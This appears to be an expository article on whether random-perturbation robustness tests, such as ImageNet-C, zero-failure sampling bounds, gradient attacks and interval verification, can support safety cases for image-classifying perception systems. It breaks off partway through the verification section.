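# Random-Perturbation Robustness Testing as a Safety Argument for Perception Systems

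## What random-perturbation tests measure and what a safety argument needs

Random-perturbation robustness testing evaluates perception models, the learned models that turn sensor data such as camera images into labels, detections or estimates. A tester takes images with known labels, disturbs them with random noise, blur or simulated weather, runs the model on the disturbed images and counts its errors. The method requires few resources and works on any model that the tester can run. It also produces a number, which is tempting to use in an argument that a car or a medical device is safe. Researchers disagree about how much such a number can support, and the disagreement concerns details of what the test measures.

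A perturbation here means any change to an input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. For example, a stop sign in thin fog is still a stop sign. A corruption is a perturbation that imitates natural degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression.

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. A list of n numbers is a point in a space with n dimensions, so a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a point in a space with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. A classifier is a perception model that picks one label from a fixed set. It divides this space into regions, and its decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. The Euclidean distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values.

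Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a tester adds to each one an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 0.1. The square of each draw averages 0.01, so the squared length of the whole perturbation averages 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7, and its length is about 5.54. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figure for images of this size. The length hardly varies between draws (by about 0.07 either way) because many small independent contributions average out. The test therefore tries many directions at practically one distance. In practice, random noise at this setting will never produce a perturbation of length 1, though someone could easily design one.

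### The test procedure and ImageNet-C

In a random-perturbation test, the tester starts with labelled images that the model did not see in training, then chooses the types of corruption and a severity scale for each. The tester also chooses the perturbation distribution, which sets how often each type and severity occurs and how random details vary, such as the grain of the noise or the shape of the fog. The tester then repeatedly draws a perturbation, applies it to an image, and records whether the model's answer matches the label. If the model errs on k of N perturbed images, k/N estimates its error rate under that distribution. A different distribution would give a different estimate for the same model and images.

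The standard example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 15 corruption types in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
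- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions. Many have physical causes. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly. The random details vary where possible, so the fog differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to measure how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen.

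Their scoring corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Let e(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s. The Corruption Error for that type is

CE(c) = [e(1, c) + … + e(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet],

where AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The mean over the 15 types is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE, which testers usually print as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a much stronger network, scored 76.7 in the 2019 paper, with 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so one might suspect that it did better on corrupted images simply because it did better on all images. A second score, the relative mCE, tests this by subtracting the clean error before taking the ratio. On that score Hendrycks and Dietterich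 found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

The abstract of the 2019 paper presents ImageNet-C as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". "Preferable" is a fair word for a comparative score, but it is a weaker claim than it may seem. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, which is not enough to work out how often it fails. The mCE also gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, frosted glass as much as fog, whereas in Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition the probability of each corruption approximates its real-world frequency.

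Current vision models still differ on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large vision model trained without human labels, compares nine general-purpose models by putting a simple linear classifier on top of each. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DINOv3 scored 19.6, PEcore 22.7, DINOv2 24.1, SigLIP 2 30.0 and Franca 40.0. (These scores can't be compared directly with ResNet-50's 76.7 from 2019 because the set-up differs.) The models differ much less on clean images, where all nine have accuracies between 84.8% and 89.3%. PEcore and SigLIP 2 are 0.2 points apart on clean images but more than seven apart on corrupted ones. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also found large differences among 36 models. They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a disturbance, averaged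 over six kinds of disturbance, including ImageNet-C. The largest DINOv2 model lost 10.3% of its correct answers, while models conventionally trained on labelled images lost 34.3% on average.

However, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, while the same models' scores still varied widely on six artificial distortions designed for the study. Sixteen classes make an easier task than the full set, which may account for some of the plateau. But Li and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply to the full benchmark, which is that today's models learn from huge collections of web images that already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones. ImageNet-C still ranks models, but the ranking now partly reflects how much ordinary corruption each model met in training. That is no problem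 for a system that will only meet ordinary corruption, but it weakens any inference from a good ImageNet-C score to good behaviour under conditions that nobody foresaw.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies this scoring scheme to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It uses 49 corruption types and replaces AlexNet with another reference model. On one set of questions, the best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model. The ranking changed when the benchmark instead measured each model's decline relative to how much that model gained from seeing the image at all. Anyone who cites a rank in a safety argument therefore has to state which score produced it.

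All these tests assume that the perturbation doesn't change the right answer. Ford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it becomes less reliable at high severity. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for a different purpose, leaves out the top severity because the damage often hides the object. One way to check the assumption is to test human viewers. When Zimmerli and colleagues had six people classify images behind geometric masks, their accuracy stayed above 93% at every strength of masking. Leaving out unreadable images makes sense in a benchmark that compares classifiers, but it is harder to justify in a safety argument, because real fog sometimes hides a sign completely and a vehicle still has to respond sensibly.

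### Two definitions of robustness

Write x for a clean image, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for a random perturbation. The probabilistic robustness of the model at x is

PR(x) = 𝔼[ 1{f(x + δ) = y} ], with δ drawn from the perturbation distribution.

The term inside the square brackets equals 1 when the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise, so its expectation 𝔼 is the probability of a right label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, with perturbations confined to a small region around x, and interprets PR(x) as a long-run frequency, the share of copies the model labels correctly when the same image is perturbed over and over. The failure probability at x is 1 − PR(x). For corruptions such as blur, which do more than add something to the pixels, the corrupted image replaces x + δ.

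Adversarial robustness concerns the nearest error. Let W be the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and d(x, W) the distance from x to the closest of them. The model is adversarially robust at x, for a chosen distance ε, if

d(x, W) > ε.

Ford and colleagues define a model's adversarial robustness as the share of images for which no perturbation of length ε or less makes the model err.

The failure probability is the fraction of random perturbations around x that fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Adversarial robustness depends only on how close the boundary comes to x at its nearest point. A thin region of wrong answers near x can contain so small a share of the perturbations that a million random draws miss it. PR(x) is then very nearly 1, even though adversarial robustness fails at x. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic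 robustness between average-case and worst-case performance because it tolerates a small proportion of harmful perturbations around an input, while the worst-case standard tolerates none.

Both definitions concern a single image, whereas a benchmark averages over thousands, and the average doesn't show how failures are distributed among them. A score of 99% could mean a 1% chance of failure on every image, or certain failure on one image in a hundred, and those images might all show the same road sign.

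### What a safety case has to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. The claim might be that a braking system misses few enough pedestrians in daylight. The evidence includes test results, analyses and design records. In practice, most of the difficulty is in the reasoning, because a sound test result can support a different claim from the one at issue.

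*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building such a case for a machine-learning component and provides reusable patterns of argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, describes the process as six stages that produce 34 pieces of evidence. A robustness score would be one piece of evidence among many. To give an idea of the others, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists the arguments that engineers commonly make for conventional systems: conformance to standards, a record of use, field testing, simulation and formal proof. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds templates for "argument defeaters", which are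 reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim. An obvious defeater for a noise test is that its noise does not resemble anything the camera will encounter.

That defeater is hard to assess without a written specification of the conditions in which the system has to work, such as road types, speeds, light and weather. This specification is called the operational design domain, or ODD. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes a related definition from a draft ISO standard, in which a neural network's "domain" is its possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. Some domains are much easier to control than others. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) contrasts border-control cameras, whose surroundings an operator can largely standardise, with traffic-sign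 recognition, where season, weather, dirt, damage and ageing sensors all change the image.

People use robustness tests in support of at least three different claims:

1. The average error is low: over the perturbed images in the test, the model seldom errs.
2. The failure probability in operation is below some number, for instance one misread sign in 100,000.
3. No error exists in a defined set, for instance among all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount at each pixel.

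Berghoff and colleagues' experiments show how one test result bears on each of these. They took a network that others had trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign and 12,630 test images. It recognised 99.0% of the signs correctly. They then scored its robustness to various kinds of change as the share of correctly recognised images for which the test found no harmful change within the permitted range. Under Gaussian noise the network scored at least 93.9%.

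This is good evidence that the average error is low. On at least 0.990 × 0.939, or about 93%, of the test images, the system was right about the original and every noisy copy. Since one failure disqualifies an image, the average error over all the noisy copies should be below the remaining 7%, possibly far below it.

The claim about operation needs information that the noise test does not provide. The probability of failure on the road is the sum, over all conditions, of how often each occurs times how often the model fails in it. A hypothetical model that errs on 2% of signs in clear weather and 30% in fog would err on about 2.3% overall if fog made up 1% of driving, and on 7.6% if fog made up 20%. The network's noise score would supply one term of such a sum, and only if the artificial noise matched what the camera produces in bad light. Berghoff and colleagues also tested stickers like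 those people put on signs in cities and found very low robustness to them. A bound of 7% is also far above one in 100,000.

A good noise score cannot establish that no error exists, because the test tries only some of the perturbations in any set of interest. A single failure would refute that claim, and a different test found many. Berghoff and colleagues let each pixel value change independently by less than a small threshold, searched for a harmful pattern, and found one for virtually every image. The network they tested was 99.0% accurate and fairly steady under Gaussian noise, yet it had errors close to almost everything it recognised. A smaller network with 97.4% accuracy was robust on about half its images, so higher clean accuracy did not mean greater robustness either. Berghoff and colleagues had trained both networks with very limited resources and expected carmakers' models to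 be more robust on average. However, the relevant finding is the gap between the results of the noise test and the pattern search, which more training would not obviously remove.

People disagree about which of these claims a safety argument needs. Some hold that a measured failure probability suffices. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the proportion of inputs that violate a requirement, whereas formal verification would show only that violations are possible. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) treats such estimates as more practical than worst-case analysis and discusses how to include them in the safety case for a whole system. Others hold that only worst-case evaluation suffices, because any error that exists can occur and an attacker may deliberately cause it. A third view is that the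 source of the perturbations matters most, and that they must come from the operating conditions or the measured probability will not apply to the system in use. Proponents of the three views disagree on four factual questions: whether random noise can reveal worst-case weakness, what random tests miss when the parts of a perturbation vary together, how small a failure probability sampling can establish, and whether a result for the model carries over to the system around it.

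## The case for a measured failure probability

People who accept a failure probability as safety evidence start from the fact that fog and sensor noise do not depend on the model or where its decision boundary lies. When disturbances arise by chance, the harm they do depends on how often they make the model fail. If the model is wrong on an input close to a given image, but random disturbances almost never produce that input, the error adds almost nothing to the expected harm.

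Webb and colleagues add that most practical applications have "some acceptable level of risk". Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody is likely to train one that never errs, and a network large enough to be useful is probably too large to be formally proved free of errors. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to put the vehicle on the road. Nearly every candidate network will have some error, so a test that only checks whether errors exist gives the manufacturer no way to choose between networks or judge whether any is good enough.

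Safety engineers already specify a probability of failure per demand for systems that act on request, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, and a rate of failures over time for systems that run continuously, such as flight control software. Zhao points to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, as sources of risk thresholds that depend on how critical the system is. Regulators also apply the principle that residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, should be as low as reasonably practicable. None of this requires a shutdown system that cannot fail, and Zhao sees no reason to demand more of a perception model in a benign environment. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input, so its failure probability comes from chance in which inputs arrive rather than from random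 faults like those of a worn relay.

The two standards can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose models A and B each classify a million randomly disturbed images. Model A has a region of wrong answers near every image, but a random disturbance lands in it only once in a billion tries. Model B has no such region near 99% of the images and fails half the time on the other 1%. B is adversarially robust on 99% of the images and A on none, yet A should make about 0.001 errors in total and B about 5,000.

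Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, give a less extreme example from medicine. Imaging equipment adds random noise and varies between hospitals. Training a disease classifier against worst-case perturbations might make it adversarially robust on 80% of test images, while random noise often fools it on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is adversarially robust on far fewer images. Whether they are right depends on how often noise fools the first network. If noise fools it with probability q on those 20% of images, its overall failure probability is 0.2q, which exceeds the second network's 5% only when q is above 25%. A hospital would need to know q, and adversarial robustness gives no information about it.

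A plain failure probability also counts all errors equally, although missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a shadow. Wang, Webb and Rainforth therefore let the tester replace the error count with a loss that weights some mistakes more heavily, averaged over images and perturbations. They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, weighting errors on the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as the rest. Under Gaussian noise, a network trained normally had a loss several orders of magnitude higher than one trained on noisy digits. The noise-trained network's loss on noisy test images was lower than the other network's loss on clean ones.

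### What robustness to noise costs

The same paper compared four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. One network trained on clean images and two on images with random noise. The fourth had adversarial training, in which a search finds a harmful perturbation of each training image and the network learns from the perturbed image. "Small" noise changes each pixel value by at most about 8 steps out of 255, and "large" noise is about three times as strong. The last column gives accuracy against harmful perturbations of the small size, found by search.

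| Training | Clean images | Small noise | Large noise | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Small noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Large noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Training on small noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points and gave the best result under small noise. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points and took about six times as long. It also carried over poorly to new images, since the network withstood the search on 67.3% of its training images but only 40.1% of the test images. Wang, Webb and Rainforth give a theoretical reason to expect this gap between training and test performance. Their bound on the gap for random noise grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, whereas the complexity term that governs the adversarial gap grows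 at least with the square root of the number of input values. This fits what they observed, though it doesn't prove that adversarial training must carry over badly.

The second network is therefore the best of the four for someone who expects only small random noise, even though a search finds an error near almost every image. The choice of training method is less clear than this table suggests, because Zhang and colleagues later found that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness as well. The case for measuring failure probability doesn't depend on which training method is better, since a tester can estimate it for any network.

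### What a run of error-free tests establishes

Suppose a tester draws n perturbations independently from a stated distribution and the model makes no errors. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true failure probability p might not be. If it is p, each draw passes with probability 1 − p, and all n draws pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A large p would make an error-free run very unlikely. Choose a small number α, such as 0.05, and rule out every p for which an error-free run would have a probability below α. The values that remain satisfy (1 − p)^n ≥ α, which rearranges to

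p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound at confidence 1 − α. For large n it is very close to ln(1/α)/n. Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the 95% bound is about 3/n. With n = 30,000 the exact expression gives 0.0000999, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about one in 10,000.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure probability were above one in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such test runs would finish without an error. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Calculating that chance would require a prior judgement about how good the model was likely to be.

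At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so cutting the risk of a wrong conclusion from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more draws. The number of draws also rises in inverse proportion to the failure probability being tested, so showing that it is below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 error-free draws. Rare-event estimators aim to reduce that number by steering the draws towards errors. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network, which explains much of the method's appeal, since formal proofs become much harder as networks grow.

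Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, reach a similar guarantee by a different route. For each noisy copy of an image they compute the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for one particular wrong class. They then take the smallest margin in the sample. If it is not negative, the noise never made the network prefer that wrong class, and they prove that the probability of this mistake is at most p₀, at confidence 1 − α, provided that

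n ≥ (2/p₀)(ln(1/α) + 1).

For p₀ = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this condition requires 25,026 draws, while the zero-failure bound requires only 11,508 for the same conclusion. The condition comes from a general theorem about optimisation problems with random constraints, so it is sufficient but stricter than necessary for this simple case.

Anderson and Sojoudi used the method to find how much noise several MNIST networks could tolerate when each pixel value changed by a random amount up to some radius. For the largest ReLU network, sampling certified an average radius of 0.569 at a failure probability of 0.001. A worst-case method certified only 0.0096 on the same network, a radius nearly 60 times smaller. Part of that gap probably comes from the worst-case method, whose bounds they consider too loose for networks of this kind. Their radii also make the networks look somewhat more robust than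 they are, because each one covers confusion with only a single wrong class, chosen at random, on only ten images. If any wrong answer counted as a failure, the radii could only stay the same or shrink.

Searching for the largest radius also raises the chance of a wrong pass. The algorithm tries one radius after another with fresh samples, and each trial has a small chance of passing when it shouldn't. Over 20 trials, the chance of at least one wrong pass could be 20 times as high as for a single trial. This hardly matters at α = 0.00001, but it would matter a great deal at the usual 5%. A developer who retests a model until it gets through an error-free run has the same problem.

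### When some errors occur

A test of 30,000 draws may well produce a few errors. The familiar margin of error, based on the bell curve, works badly here because it depends on the observed rate. With no errors at all it shrinks to zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. The exact binomial interval avoids this by extending the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound. If the model errs on k of n draws, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly α:

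Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n − i) = α.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n draws are errors. When k = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = α again. For 30,000 draws at 95% confidence, the upper limits are:

| Errors | Observed rate per 10,000 | Upper limit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
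| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, the value of p at which k or more errors would be just as improbable, and it splits the 5% between the two ends. For three errors, the interval is 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000. A safety argument mostly needs the upper limit. As the table shows, a single error raises it from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300, so one error doesn't ruin the evidence.

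All of this assumes independent draws. Thirty thousand noisy copies of one photograph support a claim about that photograph only. Ten copies each of 3,000 photographs are not 30,000 independent draws, because if a photograph fails under any noise, all ten of its copies fail together. In the worst case, the sample is equivalent to only 3,000 independent draws, and the zero-failure bound rises to one in 1,000. For a claim about the average over all images, taking a new image for each draw is better. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one perturbation per image is often accurate enough, because errors in the estimates for single images cancel out over a large dataset.

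### Tolerating a small share of errors per image

The medical network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall might still misdiagnose the same 5% of patients however often the hospital repeats the scan. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, deal with this by setting a tolerance ρ for each image. The model passes on an image only if the share of perturbations that make it err is no more than ρ. The goal of training is then to minimise

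P₍x,y₎[ P_δ[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ ].

The inner probability is the failure probability at x, and the outer one is the share of images whose failure probability exceeds the tolerance ρ. With ρ = 0.01, an image passes if the model withstands at least 99% of its perturbations. With ρ = 0, the standard is almost the worst-case one, but an image can still pass if it has errors that random draws have zero probability of hitting.

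Counts of passes and failures change in jumps, so they give a training algorithm little guidance about which way to adjust the network. Robey and colleagues replace them with a measure from finance, the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations. Write ℓ(δ) for the model's loss under perturbation δ. The measure is

CVaR = min over t of { t + 𝔼[max(ℓ(δ) − t, 0)] / ρ }.

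Suppose that ρ = 0.05 and that, of 100 perturbations of one image, 95 give a loss of 0.1 and the other five give losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary average is 0.245 and the maximum is 5. The conditional value-at-risk is 3, the average of the worst five. The formula also gives 3 at t = 0.1. The excess losses add up to 14.5, so they average 0.145 over the 100 draws, and 0.1 + 0.145/0.05 = 3. As ρ falls towards zero the measure approaches the maximum, and at ρ = 1 it is the ordinary average. The training algorithm draws perturbations at random, adjusts t, and then updates the network using only the losses above t. Finding the best t is an easy, convex problem, unlike finding the worst perturbation of a deep network.

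On CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 8/255 at each pixel, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 93.8%, close to the 94.4% from ordinary training. It withstood at least 99% of perturbations on 88.6% of the test images, compared with 82.9% for the best of the other methods. Its accuracy against a worst-case search was 0.7%. Robey and colleagues describe drawing 100 perturbations per image. If the 88.6% relies on the same number, that is too few to certify any single image at the 99% level, because 100 draws without an error give an upper limit of only about 3% on the failure probability. The score is still useful for comparing training methods.

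They also claim an advantage in sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to come close to the best available model. In the introduction, they say that their method has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, whereas that of adversarial learning can be arbitrarily high. Their theorem is narrower, showing that for any fixed ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is some family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs a number of examples proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀), while a constant number is enough for any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀. The family depends on ρ₀, and nothing in the theorem implies that the deep networks in a car belong to such a family. The theorem proves that a tiny tolerance can make learning much easier, but not that it usually does. It also concerns training examples, so it doesn't reduce the number of test draws that a safety claim requires.

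A second theorem helps explain why tolerance reduces accuracy so little. It concerns two bell-shaped clusters of points in d dimensions and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. For any ρ above zero and up to one half, the gap between the best achievable error under this standard and the best achievable ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but at ρ = 0 it does not vanish. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random perturbation moves a point almost parallel to the boundary, so a model can withstand nearly all such perturbations without losing accuracy.

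### The choice of distribution

A failure probability holds only for the perturbation distribution used to measure it. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the network with ordinary training misclassified 10.6% of images under small noise and 42.4% under large noise. Testing a million small perturbations would have produced a very narrow interval around 10.6%, but nobody could have predicted the error rate under large noise from that interval.

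Some proponents of probabilistic robustness make this objection too. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work assumes a fixed and known perturbation distribution. Most of it uses Gaussian or uniform noise for illustration and leaves the assessor to find and justify the right distribution for each application, a task they call "often infeasible in practice".

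Wang, Webb and Rainforth had already conceded that a completely accurate model of future perturbations is typically infeasible, but they don't think one is necessary. They say the distribution should reflect the perturbations the developer wants the model to withstand, and give some probability to every kind that causes concern. Their results partly support this. The network trained on large noise also did fairly well under small noise, with 88.1% accuracy, and an MNIST network trained on noise from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional very large values, coped reasonably well with uniform noise. These results suggest that a developer can train a robust model without knowing the exact distribution, but a failure probability measured under one distribution still doesn't give the failure probability under another.

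For a safety case, the better reply is that reviewers can inspect a stated distribution. If a tester states that fog makes up 1% of the draws, a reviewer can compare that figure with weather records and object that it should be 5%. If the tester kept the fog results separate, anyone can then recompute the overall failure probability without a new test. Zhao expects this kind of work for each application, with the distribution based on how the system will be used and the permitted size of a perturbation taken from the system's specification. Worst-case evaluation has the same problem, because someone has to choose the set of perturbations to search.

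Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a more cautious measure for cases where nobody can defend a single distribution. The assessor specifies a set of admissible distributions, for example all the noise that a type of sensor might produce, and reports the lowest probabilistic robustness over the set:

NPPR(x) = inf over ω in the set of 𝔼[ 1{f(x + δ) = y} ], with δ drawn from ω.

Averaged over images, this measure provably lies between adversarial robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness for any distribution in the set. If the set contains every possible distribution, the measure equals adversarial robustness, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation. The choice of set therefore matters as much as the choice of a single distribution did, although a range of plausible noise distributions is easier to defend than one exact distribution.

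In practice, the search for the least favourable distribution covers only mixtures of a limited number of Gaussians, adjusting the mixture to make the model err more often. On CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, this gave lower robustness estimates than the usual fixed distributions. But a limited search can miss the true minimum, so the estimate may still be too optimistic. The search also uses only labelled images and the model's responses to them, with no recordings of real sensor noise, so it doesn't show whether a camera could produce the harmful noise it finds within the permitted limits.

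Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of failure probability may be unsuitable where there is "an explicit and effective adversary". An attacker can use harmful inputs that sampling would never find, so the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are.

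## The case for worst-case evaluation

Random disturbances almost never cause errors in model A from the earlier comparison, but an attacker who knows which disturbances do can cause an error every time. Repeated errors can also occur without an attacker, because the disturbances in a camera's images are not independent from frame to frame. If a scratch on the lens and a low sun together produce a harmful pattern, the pattern lasts as long as both are present, and it may return at the same junction the next evening.

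Advocates of worst-case evaluation want evidence that no perturbation within stated limits causes an error. Safety requirements often have this form. A proof of such a claim holds for every perturbation distribution within the limits, so nobody has to justify choosing a particular one.

Random sampling can't prove that a system never fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against attacks, points out that a million random trials can hardly distinguish a system that fails one time in a billion from one that never fails. A failure rate that low may be good enough if disturbances in use follow the same distribution as those in the test, but they don't when an attacker chooses them or the lens is scratched.

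Goodfellow and Papernot made an early version of this argument in a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Finding n harmful inputs shows that at least n exist, but a security guarantee needs an upper limit on how many there are. The zero-failure bound limits only the probability of failure under one distribution. Goodfellow and Papernot accepted that testing on natural inputs was enough for traditional applications of machine learning. For security they wanted verification, but wrote that "so far we only know how to test."

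### Searching for errors with gradients

The cheapest worst-case method is a search. A network's gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the network, and an attacker can use them to adjust the image instead. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start at the image or at a random point within the permitted limits.
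2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone past its limit to the limit.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out.

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units is enough to show how this works and how it can fail. The hidden units compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, then each applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to give z₁ and z₂. The output is the margin m = z₁ − z₂, and the network is right when m is positive. At the "image" (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and m is 1.

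Near this point both units are active and m = 2x₂, so the attack lowers x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. If each input may change by up to 0.6, the attack can lower x₂ to −0.1, where m = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. This proves that an error exists within that limit, since anyone can run the network on (1, −0.1) and see it. If the limit is 0.3, the attack can lower x₂ only to 0.2, where m is still 0.4, so it fails.

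Now we subtract a third unit, z₃ = ReLU(10x₁ − 12.5), from the margin. This unit is off at the starting point, so it contributes nothing to the output or the gradient there. The attack with a limit of 0.3 takes the same steps as before and fails in the same place. But at (1.3, 0.2) the third unit is 0.5 and the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is an error. An attack from a random starting point would find this error only if x₁ started above 1.25, which has a probability of one in 12. Random restarts would soon solve this problem with two inputs, but a real image has thousands.

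Researchers have often concluded that a model was robust because the attack used to test it was weak. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), stronger attacks later broke most published defences. The paper proposes deliberately planting harmful inputs in a defended model and checking that the attack finds them. An attack that misses these planted errors is useless as evidence, though one that finds them might still miss others. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise treats a fixed attack's result as relevant only to the extent that the attack would find existing errors.

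A score from an attack is therefore an upper bound on adversarial robustness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a search on 40.1% of test images, but a better search might lower that figure. The bound can be close to the true robustness, as Ducoffe (2024) found in *Robustness Verification* for a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it. The predictions had to stay within set limits when the inputs changed by up to 5%. About 45% of the 1,000 test points violated this requirement, and a gradient attack found every violation. However, confirming that the attack had missed none required an exact verifier, and the network had only two hidden layers.

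### Proving that no error exists

Formal verification considers the whole set of permitted inputs at once. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W. If each input lies within ε of its value in x₀, the outputs lie in a box centred on Wx₀ that extends |W|ε in each direction, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

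In the two-unit network both hidden units have weights of size 1 on both inputs, so each hidden value can move by 2ε. The limits are:

| Quantity | Inputs change by up to 0.2 | Inputs change by up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| h₁ | 1.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| z₂, after the ReLU | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
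| Margin m = z₁ − z₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

In the middle column, the margin is at least 0.2 for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs, so none of them causes an error. In the right-hand column, the lower limit is negative, which doesn't show whether an error exists. A margin of −0.2 would require z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 1.1 together, but z₁ is 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.7, and z₂ is 1.1 only when x₁ is 1.3, so no single input produces both. Interval propagation includes this impossible combination because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs.

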